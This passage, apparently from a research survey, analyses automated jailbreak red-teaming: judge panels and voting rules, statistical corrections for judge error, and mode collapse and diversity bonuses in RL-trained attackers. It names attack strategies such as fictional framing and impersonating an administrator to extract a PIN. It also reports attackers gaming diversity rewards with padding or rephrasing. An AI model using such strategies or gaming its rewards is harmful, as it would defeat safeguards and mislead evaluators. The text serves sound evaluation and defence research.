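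H4RM3L almost never worked. In 46,956 attempts against each model, the panel confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Franco did not run H4RM3L or PAIR against Fable 5.1.

The models also had different weak points. Against Fable 5.1, PAP succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, while Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests such as exploit development. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation.

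### How many votes should a success need?

Franco kept every judge's verdict, so it is possible to see what happens under other voting rules. These are the success rates for TAP and PAP together, with 15,652 attempts against each model:

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 4.45% |
| 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 4.13% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 9.35% | 3.53% |
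| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 8.19% | 2.72% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 4.11% | 0.82% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two votes are enough to count an attack as successful, but Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more are required. When the vote must be unanimous, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 is three times that against Opus 4.8.

One explanation is that more of the flagged responses from Opus 4.8 were borderline. Another is that the scorer changed. Qwen3.7 Max scored the TAP attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the attacker model itself scored those on Fable 5.1. If the attacker model was a stricter scorer, fewer doubtful responses would have reached the panel, which would fit the rejection rate of only 6.2%.

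All three PAP campaigns used the same scorer, which makes them a useful check. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 in these campaigns, both before and after the panel voted. Opus 4.8 ranks weakest under the lenient rules only because of TAP, where the scorers differed. The second round also used a newer Qwen model as the attacker, so even the difference in PAP results can't be attributed to the targets alone.

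The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of all flagged attempts, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Gemini called about 1,370 responses harmful in the whole study, and in at least 986 of those cases, all from the TAP and PAP campaigns, the other four judges agreed. That leaves at most about 380 other votes from Gemini. About 1,620 attempts in those campaigns got exactly four of five votes, so in at least three-quarters of them the dissenter must have been Gemini.

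In practice, the four-vote rule usually required all four judges other than Gemini to agree. Raising the threshold to five votes mostly adds Gemini's standard of harm. Franco's data can't show whether Gemini was too strict or the others too lenient, because people did not label the responses at scale.

An earlier edition of the study had the opposite problem. It required two votes from three judges, but one judge confirmed 99–100% of the flagged attempts, so an attempt almost always passed if either of the other two agreed. Franco says, less exactly, that this judge effectively decided the vote alone.

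Replacing the panel reduced the total number of confirmed attacks from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5, but confirmed PAIR attacks on Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177. A study that uses a panel should therefore report how often each judge confirms an attack, as well as the number of votes required.

### Attempts that got no response

No voting rule can turn an empty response into a jailbreak, so a model that often returns nothing will have a lower success rate. Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of the TAP and PAP attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only attempts that got a response:

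| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP disappears. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better against TAP's tree search mainly because it more often declined to reply. Under PAP the models remain far apart, so differences in response rates don't explain that gap.

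An attempt that got an empty response should count in the denominator if a safety filter withheld the response, because the attack failed, but not if a technical fault lost it, because the attempt then tested nothing. The rates for answered attempts also compare different sets of requests, since each model left different ones unanswered. If Fable 5 tended to return nothing to the most dangerous requests, its answered attempts would not be a fair sample of the 7,826.

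### What a second stage can't recover

A panel that reviews only flagged attempts can raise precision but can't raise recall. Suppose 1,000 responses include 50 real jailbreaks. The scorer catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 38 harmless responses, which gives a reported success rate of 6.8% and a precision of 44%. The panel then confirms 27 of the 30 real jailbreaks and 4 of the 38 false positives.

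Precision is now 87%, a big improvement for anyone studying or fixing the jailbreaks. But the reported success rate is 3.1%, below the true rate of 5%, because twenty jailbreaks never reached the panel and the panel rejected three that did. The final rate is too low by about as much as the scorer's was too high.

Even a low miss rate could matter in Franco's study. The scorer marked about 14,000 of the TAP and PAP attempts on Opus 4.8 as failures. If 1% of those contained a real jailbreak, the study would have missed about 140 successes beyond the 902 that the panel confirmed.

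*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if a judge ends the search once it scores a response as a success, it also affects which responses later judges receive. The panel rejected about 1,800 apparent PAIR successes against Opus 4.8, and some of those searches might have found a real jailbreak if they had continued.

Franco calls the published rates lower bounds because the panel never saw the jailbreaks that the scorer missed. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel's false positives don't outnumber those missed jailbreaks. Franco read some of the unanimously confirmed PAP responses from Fable 5.1 and found no pattern of false positives. But unanimous verdicts are probably the easiest to get right, and a small sample from one campaign is weak evidence about the 4–1 votes.

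### Why five judges don't give five independent opinions

A panel would be very accurate if its members made unrelated mistakes. If five judges each had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors were independent, a panel that required at least four votes to flag a response would wrongly flag about 0.05% of harmless responses and still catch 92% of jailbreaks. But if the judges all made their mistakes on the same responses, the panel's false-positive rate would stay at 10% no matter how many votes it required.

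Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had already given their answers, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

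effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

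Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much. As the number of judges k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Weighting the judges by their accuracy also made little difference.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies, and a panel with one judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Mixing families is still a sensible precaution against judges favoring models from their own family.

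*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open models that compared pairs of answers, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. At the two studies' correlations, a panel of five would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.7 independent judges.

Neither study used jailbreaks, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Judges could be more independent when they grade attacks, but they could also be less independent, because a scorer in the attack loop has already selected responses that look harmful to a model. Franco's four more lenient judges agreed with one another on 81–89% of attempts, but without human labels we can't tell how much of that agreement was shared error.

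Judges can disagree often without affecting the success rate. The three judges in *ADVERSA* gave the same score on a five-point scale only 41–60% of the time, but most disagreements were about whether a response was a hard or soft refusal, which doesn't affect whether the attack succeeded. All three judges gave high scores to each of the four jailbreaks. *ADVERSA* interprets this as a sign of high precision, but Kohli's results show that a unanimous panel can be wrong.

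Another option is to report each judge's results separately. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, found only moderate correlation between jailbreak judges' verdicts, so they tested their defence with six judges, and it came out ahead with all six. Separate results show readers whether a conclusion depends on one judge's standard, but they don't establish the true success rate.

### Correcting a success rate for judge error

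If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate the true success rate without finding out which verdicts were wrong. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected ASR, with the judge's reported ASR as the observed rate, gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a form of it for estimating how often a model fails. The correction requires a judge that does better than random guessing, meaning its recall is higher than its false-positive rate.

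Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses as successful jailbreaks, a success rate of 10%, and that its false-positive rate is 8% and its recall is 90%. The corrected success rate is (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or 2.4%, which is about 24 real jailbreaks. The judge correctly flags about 22 of these and wrongly flags about 78 of the 976 harmless responses.

The corrected success rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. It would be 3.6% if the false-positive rate were 7%, 1.2% if it were 9%, and negative if it were 11%. Recall matters much less when attacks rarely work. Lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the corrected rate from 2.4% to 2.8%.

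Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough takes many labels. If a judge wrongly flags 16 of 200 harmless responses, its measured rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 12.6%. The corrected success rate could be anything from zero to 5.9%. To narrow the interval to plus or minus one percentage point, people would have to label about 2,800 harmless responses.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses with both human labels and judge verdicts. The fraction's denominator, recall minus the false-positive rate, is also a measure of the judge's quality called Youden's J. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

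### What happens when error rates differ

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every attack and target can make comparisons worse, although it saves on expensive labels. Suppose that two attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of the jailbreaks from both. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless responses from the first attack, which produces clear text, and 8% of those from the second, which produces garbled text.

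| | Clear text | Garbled text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 points |
| Judge's success rate | 6.4% | 12.1% | 5.7 points |
| Corrected with a shared 5% false-positive rate | 1.6% | 8.4% | 6.7 points |

(The last gap differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

The correction widened a gap that should not exist. This always happens when both results share the same error rates, because the formula subtracts the same amount from each and divides by the same number. It makes the difference look bigger and can never reverse a wrong ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which add strings of nonsense to a request may get this undeserved advantage in practice, because they may produce more of the confused responses that judges mistake for successes.

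*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates the problem using two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, it scored 12.7 points lower. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The confidence interval for that deficit ran from 19 to 49 points, which excludes zero and would have given a reader good reason to trust the wrong ranking.

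Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge was almost useless on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, and the formula magnified every small error.

Correcting a jailbreak success rate with error rates measured on a different dataset can also make it less accurate. JADES was the most accurate of the six methods in Mu's comparison. On the JailbreakQR dataset, the published figures imply that it has a recall of 90.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. On JailMeter-Eva, JADES reported a success rate of 23.3%, when the true rate was 22.1%. Correcting it with the error rates from JailbreakQR gives 20.7%, which is slightly further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

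### What a human-labelled sample adds

Labels from the same attack and target avoid borrowed error rates. They also allow a safer method than the correction formula, called PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference), which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine the estimate:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

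Suppose that people find jailbreaks in 3% of a random sample, while the judge flags 9% of that sample and 10% of all responses. The sample seems to contain slightly too few suspicious responses, so with λ set to 0.2 the estimate rises to 3.2%. λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, so it isn't a complete solution either.

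Human labels can show how many jailbreaks a strict judge misses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI had GPT-5.4 mini rate each response on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the goal and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if it passed all three tests. When people labelled 600 of the attempts, they found that the judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% but had missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks.

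The judge's error rates also varied by subject. It missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless responses about chemical threats, but less than 3% in every other area. Correcting all scores with a single pair of error rates would therefore distort comparisons between subjects.

Even the 23.6% figure needs careful interpretation because of how the researchers chose the sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they picked equal numbers of attempts the judge had flagged and attempts it had passed. The published percentages are consistent with 58 missed jailbreaks in total. If nearly all of these came from the roughly 200 passed attempts on Grok and Gemini, more than a quarter of those attempts were jailbreaks.

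In a run where the judge flags only 20% of responses, the same error rates would cause it to miss about 55% of the jailbreaks, because it would have passed many more of the responses. A sample balanced between flagged and passed responses is good for finding errors, but researchers have to weight the results to match the full run before using them in a correction.

Timm and colleagues also had people recheck every case where the judge and the human label disagreed. This fixes some human mistakes but misses cases where the two agreed and were both wrong, so it can make the judge look better than it is. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would help correct for this.

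For a pipeline like Franco's, people could label random samples from the attempts that the panel confirmed, those it rejected and those the scorer never flagged. In the TAP and PAP attacks on Opus 4.8, these groups contain 902, about 750 and about 14,000 attempts. Suppose people label 200 from each group and find 180, 60 and 2 real jailbreaks. Multiplying each group's share of real jailbreaks by its size and adding the results gives about 1,180 jailbreaks, or a success rate of 7.5%, compared with the panel's 5.76%.

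Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged attempts. Two jailbreaks in 200 are consistent with a true share of about 0.3% to 3.6%, which would put the overall rate between 6.9% and 9.8%. Labeling more of these attempts would therefore reduce the uncertainty most, although someone would have to read the many responses in each TAP attempt.

They would also have to read each response to the end. Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational introduction, but then supplied the harmful content.

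## Why do trained attackers converge on a few attacks?

Mode collapse, where an attacker keeps writing the same few attacks, can happen even with a perfect judge because it results largely from the training objective.

### Why one good attack is enough

An attacker trained only to maximise reward gains nothing from varying its attacks. If two attacks each have an average reward of 0.9, alternating between them earns the same average as repeating one. If the second attack earns only 0.8, each use of it lowers the average, so the best policy is never to use it. Korbak and Perez (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a language model's output.

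Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes attack y, p(y) the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and b the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

E[R(y)] − b × KL(p, p₀), where KL(p, p₀) = E[log(p(y) / p₀(y))]

Both averages are over the attacks that the trained attacker writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models write every attack equally often, and it grows as they move apart. Putting both terms under one average gives

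−b × E[log(p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(R(y)/b)))]

Let Z be the sum of p₀(y) exp(R(y)/b) over all attacks. Dividing by Z turns those values into a probability distribution, p*, and the objective becomes b log Z − b × KL(p, p*). Z doesn't depend on the trained attacker, and the divergence can't fall below zero, so the optimum is p = p*:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/b) / Z

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the same formula for red teaming. It means that a small difference in reward can become a huge difference in probability. Take two attacks that the starting model writes equally often, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Their final ratio is exp(0.1/b):

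| Penalty strength b | Ratio of the better attack to the other | Share of the other attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 485 million to 1 | almost zero |

Values of b from different systems aren't directly comparable, because many trainers rescale the rewards. If a trainer divides rewards by a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 becomes a gap of 1, and the ratio at b = 0.1 rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, used a penalty of 0.1 with rescaled rewards, and its attacker's range of attacks still narrowed.

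When two attacks earn the same reward, the formula leaves their starting ratio unchanged. If the starting model writes one attack 100 times as often as the other, the optimal model does too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that diversity loss is therefore built into the objective under common settings. They also point out that weakening the penalty doesn't change this ratio. To become equally common, the rarer attack would have to earn b × log(100) more reward, which is 0.46 at b = 0.1.

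*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, since every option keeps some probability. That is true of the formula, but the attacker learns only from the attacks it writes. If the odds between two attacks are 148 to 1, a group of 16 attacks has about a 10% chance of including the rarer one.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its attacker chooses after each turn of a conversation whether to continue or stop. Within one or two training updates, it was making the same choice every time, whatever the target did. It never recovered, even when the researchers changed the reward, for example by adding a bonus for stopping after a success, because a reward can't encourage an action that the attacker no longer tries.

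### The argument that expected return causes collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the problem starts with the average itself. Expected return is the average reward, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, so common outcomes have more influence on each update. The proof uses a simplified learner that picks from a list of outcomes, with no penalty. For any two outcomes i and j,

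rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward.

For example, suppose an attacker uses a fictional framing 30% of the time and role play 10% of the time. Both always succeed and get a reward of 1, while everything else fails and gets 0. The average reward is 0.4, so both strategies have an advantage of 0.6. Weighted by how often the attacker uses each strategy, the advantage is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the fictional framing and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for role play, so the three-to-one lead grows even though the strategies work equally well.

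Sinha and colleagues also trained a model to move through a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model found both early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite a bonus for randomness. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the model reached that destination, it kept visiting both. An attack strategy that can be phrased in many ways might have a similar advantage over one with few phrasings, but the experiments did not include red teaming.

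The paper calls collapse inevitable and says that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially. But its equation implies that this growth slows as one outcome takes over, because that outcome's reward approaches the average and its advantage approaches zero. A penalty also changes where training ends up, since the optimum under a penalty keeps the starting ratio between outcomes with equal rewards. Sinha and colleagues accept that a penalty counteracts the collapse, but say that it needs careful tuning.

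### Wording, strategy and type of harm

The 2022 attacker that put the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions had converged on repetitive wording. A judge's errors can make convergence worse. Kwon and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers may give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is enough for an attacker to settle on gibberish if it hasn't yet found anything that scores higher.

An attacker can also vary its wording while repeating one strategy. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the trained attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. When the researchers added a bonus for less predictable word choices, overlap in wording between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.42 to 0.30, and the attacker's success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker also began posing as a documentary maker, a training provider or a security consultant,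 but it still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A stronger bonus made the attacks incoherent, and a different method of preserving randomness left the main strategy unchanged.

Yun and colleagues illustrate collapse by type of harm with three prompts from an attacker that an earlier team had trained specifically for variety. All three ask how to find out where a particular person lives, so they all fall under privacy. A developer who fixed everything this attacker found might learn nothing about violence or hate speech.

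### Three runs with an adapting defender

Updating the defender during training might keep the attacker from converging on a few attacks, because an attack that stops working stops earning rewards. Two studies from November 2026 tracked the variety of attacks in this setting.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack a defender, Phi-4-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on up to 64 of the successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal over its harmful answer. It also trained on answering harmless requests. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

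To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model converted each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares the average distance between attacks on the same request before and after training:

ADR = average distance for the trained attacker / average distance for the untrained attacker

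A value of 1 means no change, and 0.75 means a quarter of the variety was lost. Tava counted a run as narrowed if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacks had become more successful.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 attacker updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 attacker updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
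| Success on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on the first attempt, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

(The success rates are against the original, untrained defender.)

All three runs met the criterion only at the end. ADR declined unevenly. It rose as high as 1.66 early in the second run, and in the first run it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again.

The strategies changed too. An automated labeller sorted successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. At the final update, its share was 79% in the first run and 32% in the third. Yet the third run lost as much variety, as measured by ADR, so attacks can become more alike even when several strategies remain in use.

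Part of the measured decline may come from the attacks getting longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The confidence intervals were entirely below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the runs still lost variety, though perhaps less than a quarter of it.

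Tava also decided to stop training after seeing that all three runs had intervals below 0.75, and stopping at a favourable point can exaggerate an effect. The study had no fixed defender for comparison, so it couldn't show whether updating the defender slowed the narrowing, sped it up or had no effect.

### Does updating the defender delay the narrowing?

The follow-up by Tava (2026), *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, added that comparison in three new runs with the same models. One updated the defender as before, one kept it fixed, and one updated it but halved the attacker's learning rate.

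| | Updated defender | Fixed defender | Updated defender, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

With a fixed defender, the attacker narrowed six updates sooner, but by the end the first two runs were almost equally narrow. Tava concludes that updating the defender delays narrowing without preventing it. Slower learning doesn't seem to explain the whole delay. When 50–60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.87 with an updated defender and 0.64 with a fixed one, though each average covers at most four measurements. Halving the learning rate mostly slowed everything down, including the rise in attack success.

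The evidence for a delay is weak because each condition had only one run. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 by then. The three runs in the earlier study also updated the defender, and their ADR first fell below 0.75 after 12, 10 and 11 updates. The fixed-defender run crossed that threshold at most two updates earlier than those runs.

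Together, the studies include four runs with an updated defender and the full learning rate. After 12 updates, their ADR was 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89, compared with 0.50 for the fixed defender. By a standard t-test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A delay is therefore plausible, but establishing one would take several more runs with a fixed defender.

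The evidence that updating the defender doesn't prevent narrowing is stronger, since all four of those runs ended between 0.55 and 0.64. But they all used the same attacker, defender, judge and embedding model. Each defender update was also only about 12 optimisation steps, so heavier training might have a different effect.

### Attacks that still worked but disappeared

Tava also looked for the point in the training cycle where variety is lost. In all 72 attacker updates from the earlier study, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks they came from. In the new runs, an attack was 10–15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier attack it most resembled had succeeded rather than failed. This advantage also appeared with a fixed defender, so it doesn't depend on the defender adapting.

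In the run with an updated defender, one pattern gradually took over, and by the last four updates 83–88% of attacks began with the same four words. Late in that run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time. The attacker had largely stopped using other openings, even though they still succeeded 52% of the time. The formula predicts this when rewards differ by 0.1 and the penalty is weak.

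The findings fit the theory but don't prove it. Tava did not change the reward to see whether variety returned, or measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more probable. The common opening's advantage could come from the defender's weaknesses, or from a classifier that is more likely to count fictional answers as harmful. Nobody checked the classifier's verdicts by hand. A measure of shared three-word phrases also barely changed, because attacks on the same request shared few to begin with.

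### Attackers that repeat themselves without training

Prompted attackers such as PAIR can also repeat themselves, because they draw every attack from a model that produces some kinds of attack more often than others. In the formula, an untrained attacker corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty, which keeps it at the starting distribution. That distribution may already be narrow.

*MAD-MAX* (2025), which introduces an attacker that combines different styles, notes that PAIR produces redundant prompts and often drifts off topic. PAIR's design makes repetition likely because its parallel conversations don't share information about what has been tried. TAP's branching adds variations, but near-copies of one good prompt could fill all ten places in the next round.

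Training appears to make attackers repeat themselves more. In Tava's first study, 13–21% of pairs of attacks on the same request were near-duplicates after training, up from 0–4.5% before. The untrained attacker wrote each attack from scratch. PAIR and TAP revise earlier prompts, so they may produce more near-duplicates than it did.

### When a high success rate rests on one weakness

Suppose 850 of an attacker's 1,000 attempts succeed, and 800 of those successes use a fictional framing. The developer trains the target to refuse harmful requests framed as fiction and runs the same attacker again. If the attacker uses the same mix of attacks, its success rate falls from 85% to 5%. The target looks almost fixed, but the second run barely tests strategies that the attacker had stopped using.

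The success rate does not show whether attacks have converged. By the end of each of Tava's six runs, at least one of eight attacks succeeded on every test request, even though the attacks had become much more alike. Kwon and colleagues therefore count distinct attacks separately. Their method produced 134, with a success rate of 92%, compared with 17 for an earlier method.

A defender that trains on narrow attacks may become robust only to those attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, training against the larger of two attackers cut the defender's failure rate by about 75% on two sets of adversarial prompts, from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, the rate fell by only 39%, from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain the difference,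 but they did not test this by training a second defender on more varied attacks. They stopped defender training once the attacker's reward levelled off, partly to avoid fitting the defender too closely to a few strategies.

For a more direct comparison, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target on attacks from the earlier attacker, which tended to settle on one type of harm, and another copy on attacks from their own broader attacker. They then tested each attacker against the copy trained on the other's attacks. The broader attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the narrower one 0.07%.

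The classifier Llama Guard 2 both rewarded the attackers during training and graded these results, so it may have wrongly counted some attacks as successes. The broader attacker might have found more of these errors because it explored more widely. But classifier errors alone are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. The copy trained on narrow attacks was almost certainly still vulnerable to attacks its training had not covered.

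## Do diversity rewards widen what the attacker finds?

Maximising reward alone pushes an attacker towards a few attacks, so researchers have tried several ways to encourage variety. Some add a bonus for novelty or have the attacker fill a grid of attack types. Others train it to generate each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, retrain the target so that old attacks stop working, or reward the attacker for using strategies it has neglected. Most of these methods widened the range of attacks in their developers' tests, but the size of the gain depends heavily on what counts as a different attack.

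### Paying for novelty

A novelty bonus adds a second term to the attacker's reward:

reward = success + w × distance from other attacks

Here w sets how much novelty matters. The usual measure of distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attacks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An attacker that repeats itself loses the bonus, so a new attack can earn a higher reward even if it succeeds slightly less often.

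Hong and colleagues used diversity rewards in curiosity-driven red teaming in 2024. Later that year, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explained that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model brainstorm specific goals, then rewarded an attacker for achieving each goal and for differing from its past attempts.

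In a later comparison by Kwon and colleagues, a curiosity bonus did little to increase the variety of successful attacks. Against a small Qwen model, an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning produced about 3 distinct successful attacks in 1,024 attempts. With the bonus it produced about 4, a difference well within the variation between runs, and its success rate fell from 92% to 37%.

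The general-purpose attacker that Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA published in April 2026 had more mixed results. After reinforcement learning alone, its successful attacks were, on average, slightly more alike than those of the untrained model. The researchers then added a bonus for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model.

When Qwen3-8B was the attacker, target and judge, the diversity bonus slightly lowered the success rate on the training goals but raised it on unseen goals, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. Using Gemma-3-12B as the target and judge had produced the best attacker without the bonus, but with it, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals.

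Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse and ran each setting only once. The diversity bonus may have contributed by outweighing the reward for success. The paper's appendix gives the two terms equal weight and lists a reward of only 0.2 for a successful attack, so an unusual attack that failed could have earned more than an ordinary one that worked. The appendix lists the same rewards for the run that went well, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation.

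They also found that using the target as its own judge during training generally produced better attackers than using Qwen3-8B as the judge. The other two targets, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B, are larger than Qwen3-8B and may be better judges, so this doesn't show that models are good at judging themselves.

With a fixed reference set, the attacker can also move to one new kind of attack, far from everything in the set, and repeat it without losing the bonus. Comparing each attack with the attacker's own recent output prevents this, but it doesn't solve the more basic problem that distance is a poor measure of variety.

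### More distance, same strategy

Suppose an attacker wants the PIN from the help-desk assistant described earlier, and it always poses as an administrator. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each embedding have four numbers. The first represents the administrator pose and the other three represent whatever else the message mentions. Three attacks might look like this:

| Attack | Original version | With unrelated sentences added |
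|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 3, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 3) |

Any two of the original attacks have a cosine similarity of 9/10, so the distance between them is 0.1. The attacker then pads the three messages with remarks about the weather, football and cooking respectively. The similarity falls to 9/18 and the distance rises to 0.5. The attacker's bonus is now five times as large, but all three attacks still use the same strategy, and a target that learned to distrust people who claim to be administrators would stop them all.

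*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that writes prompt injections, earned diversity bonuses without changing its strategy. Its developers tried rewarding different wording and embedding distance, and the attacker earned these bonuses by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or putting irrelevant text at the start. Padmakumar and colleagues likewise read attacks from training with their own bonus and could not identify any new features in them.

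The subject of an attack distorts the measurement too. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, had a language model write attacks for 50 harmful requests, using each of five strategies, and measured how similar the results were:

| What the two attacks share | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Request and strategy | 0.72 |
| Request only | 0.65 |
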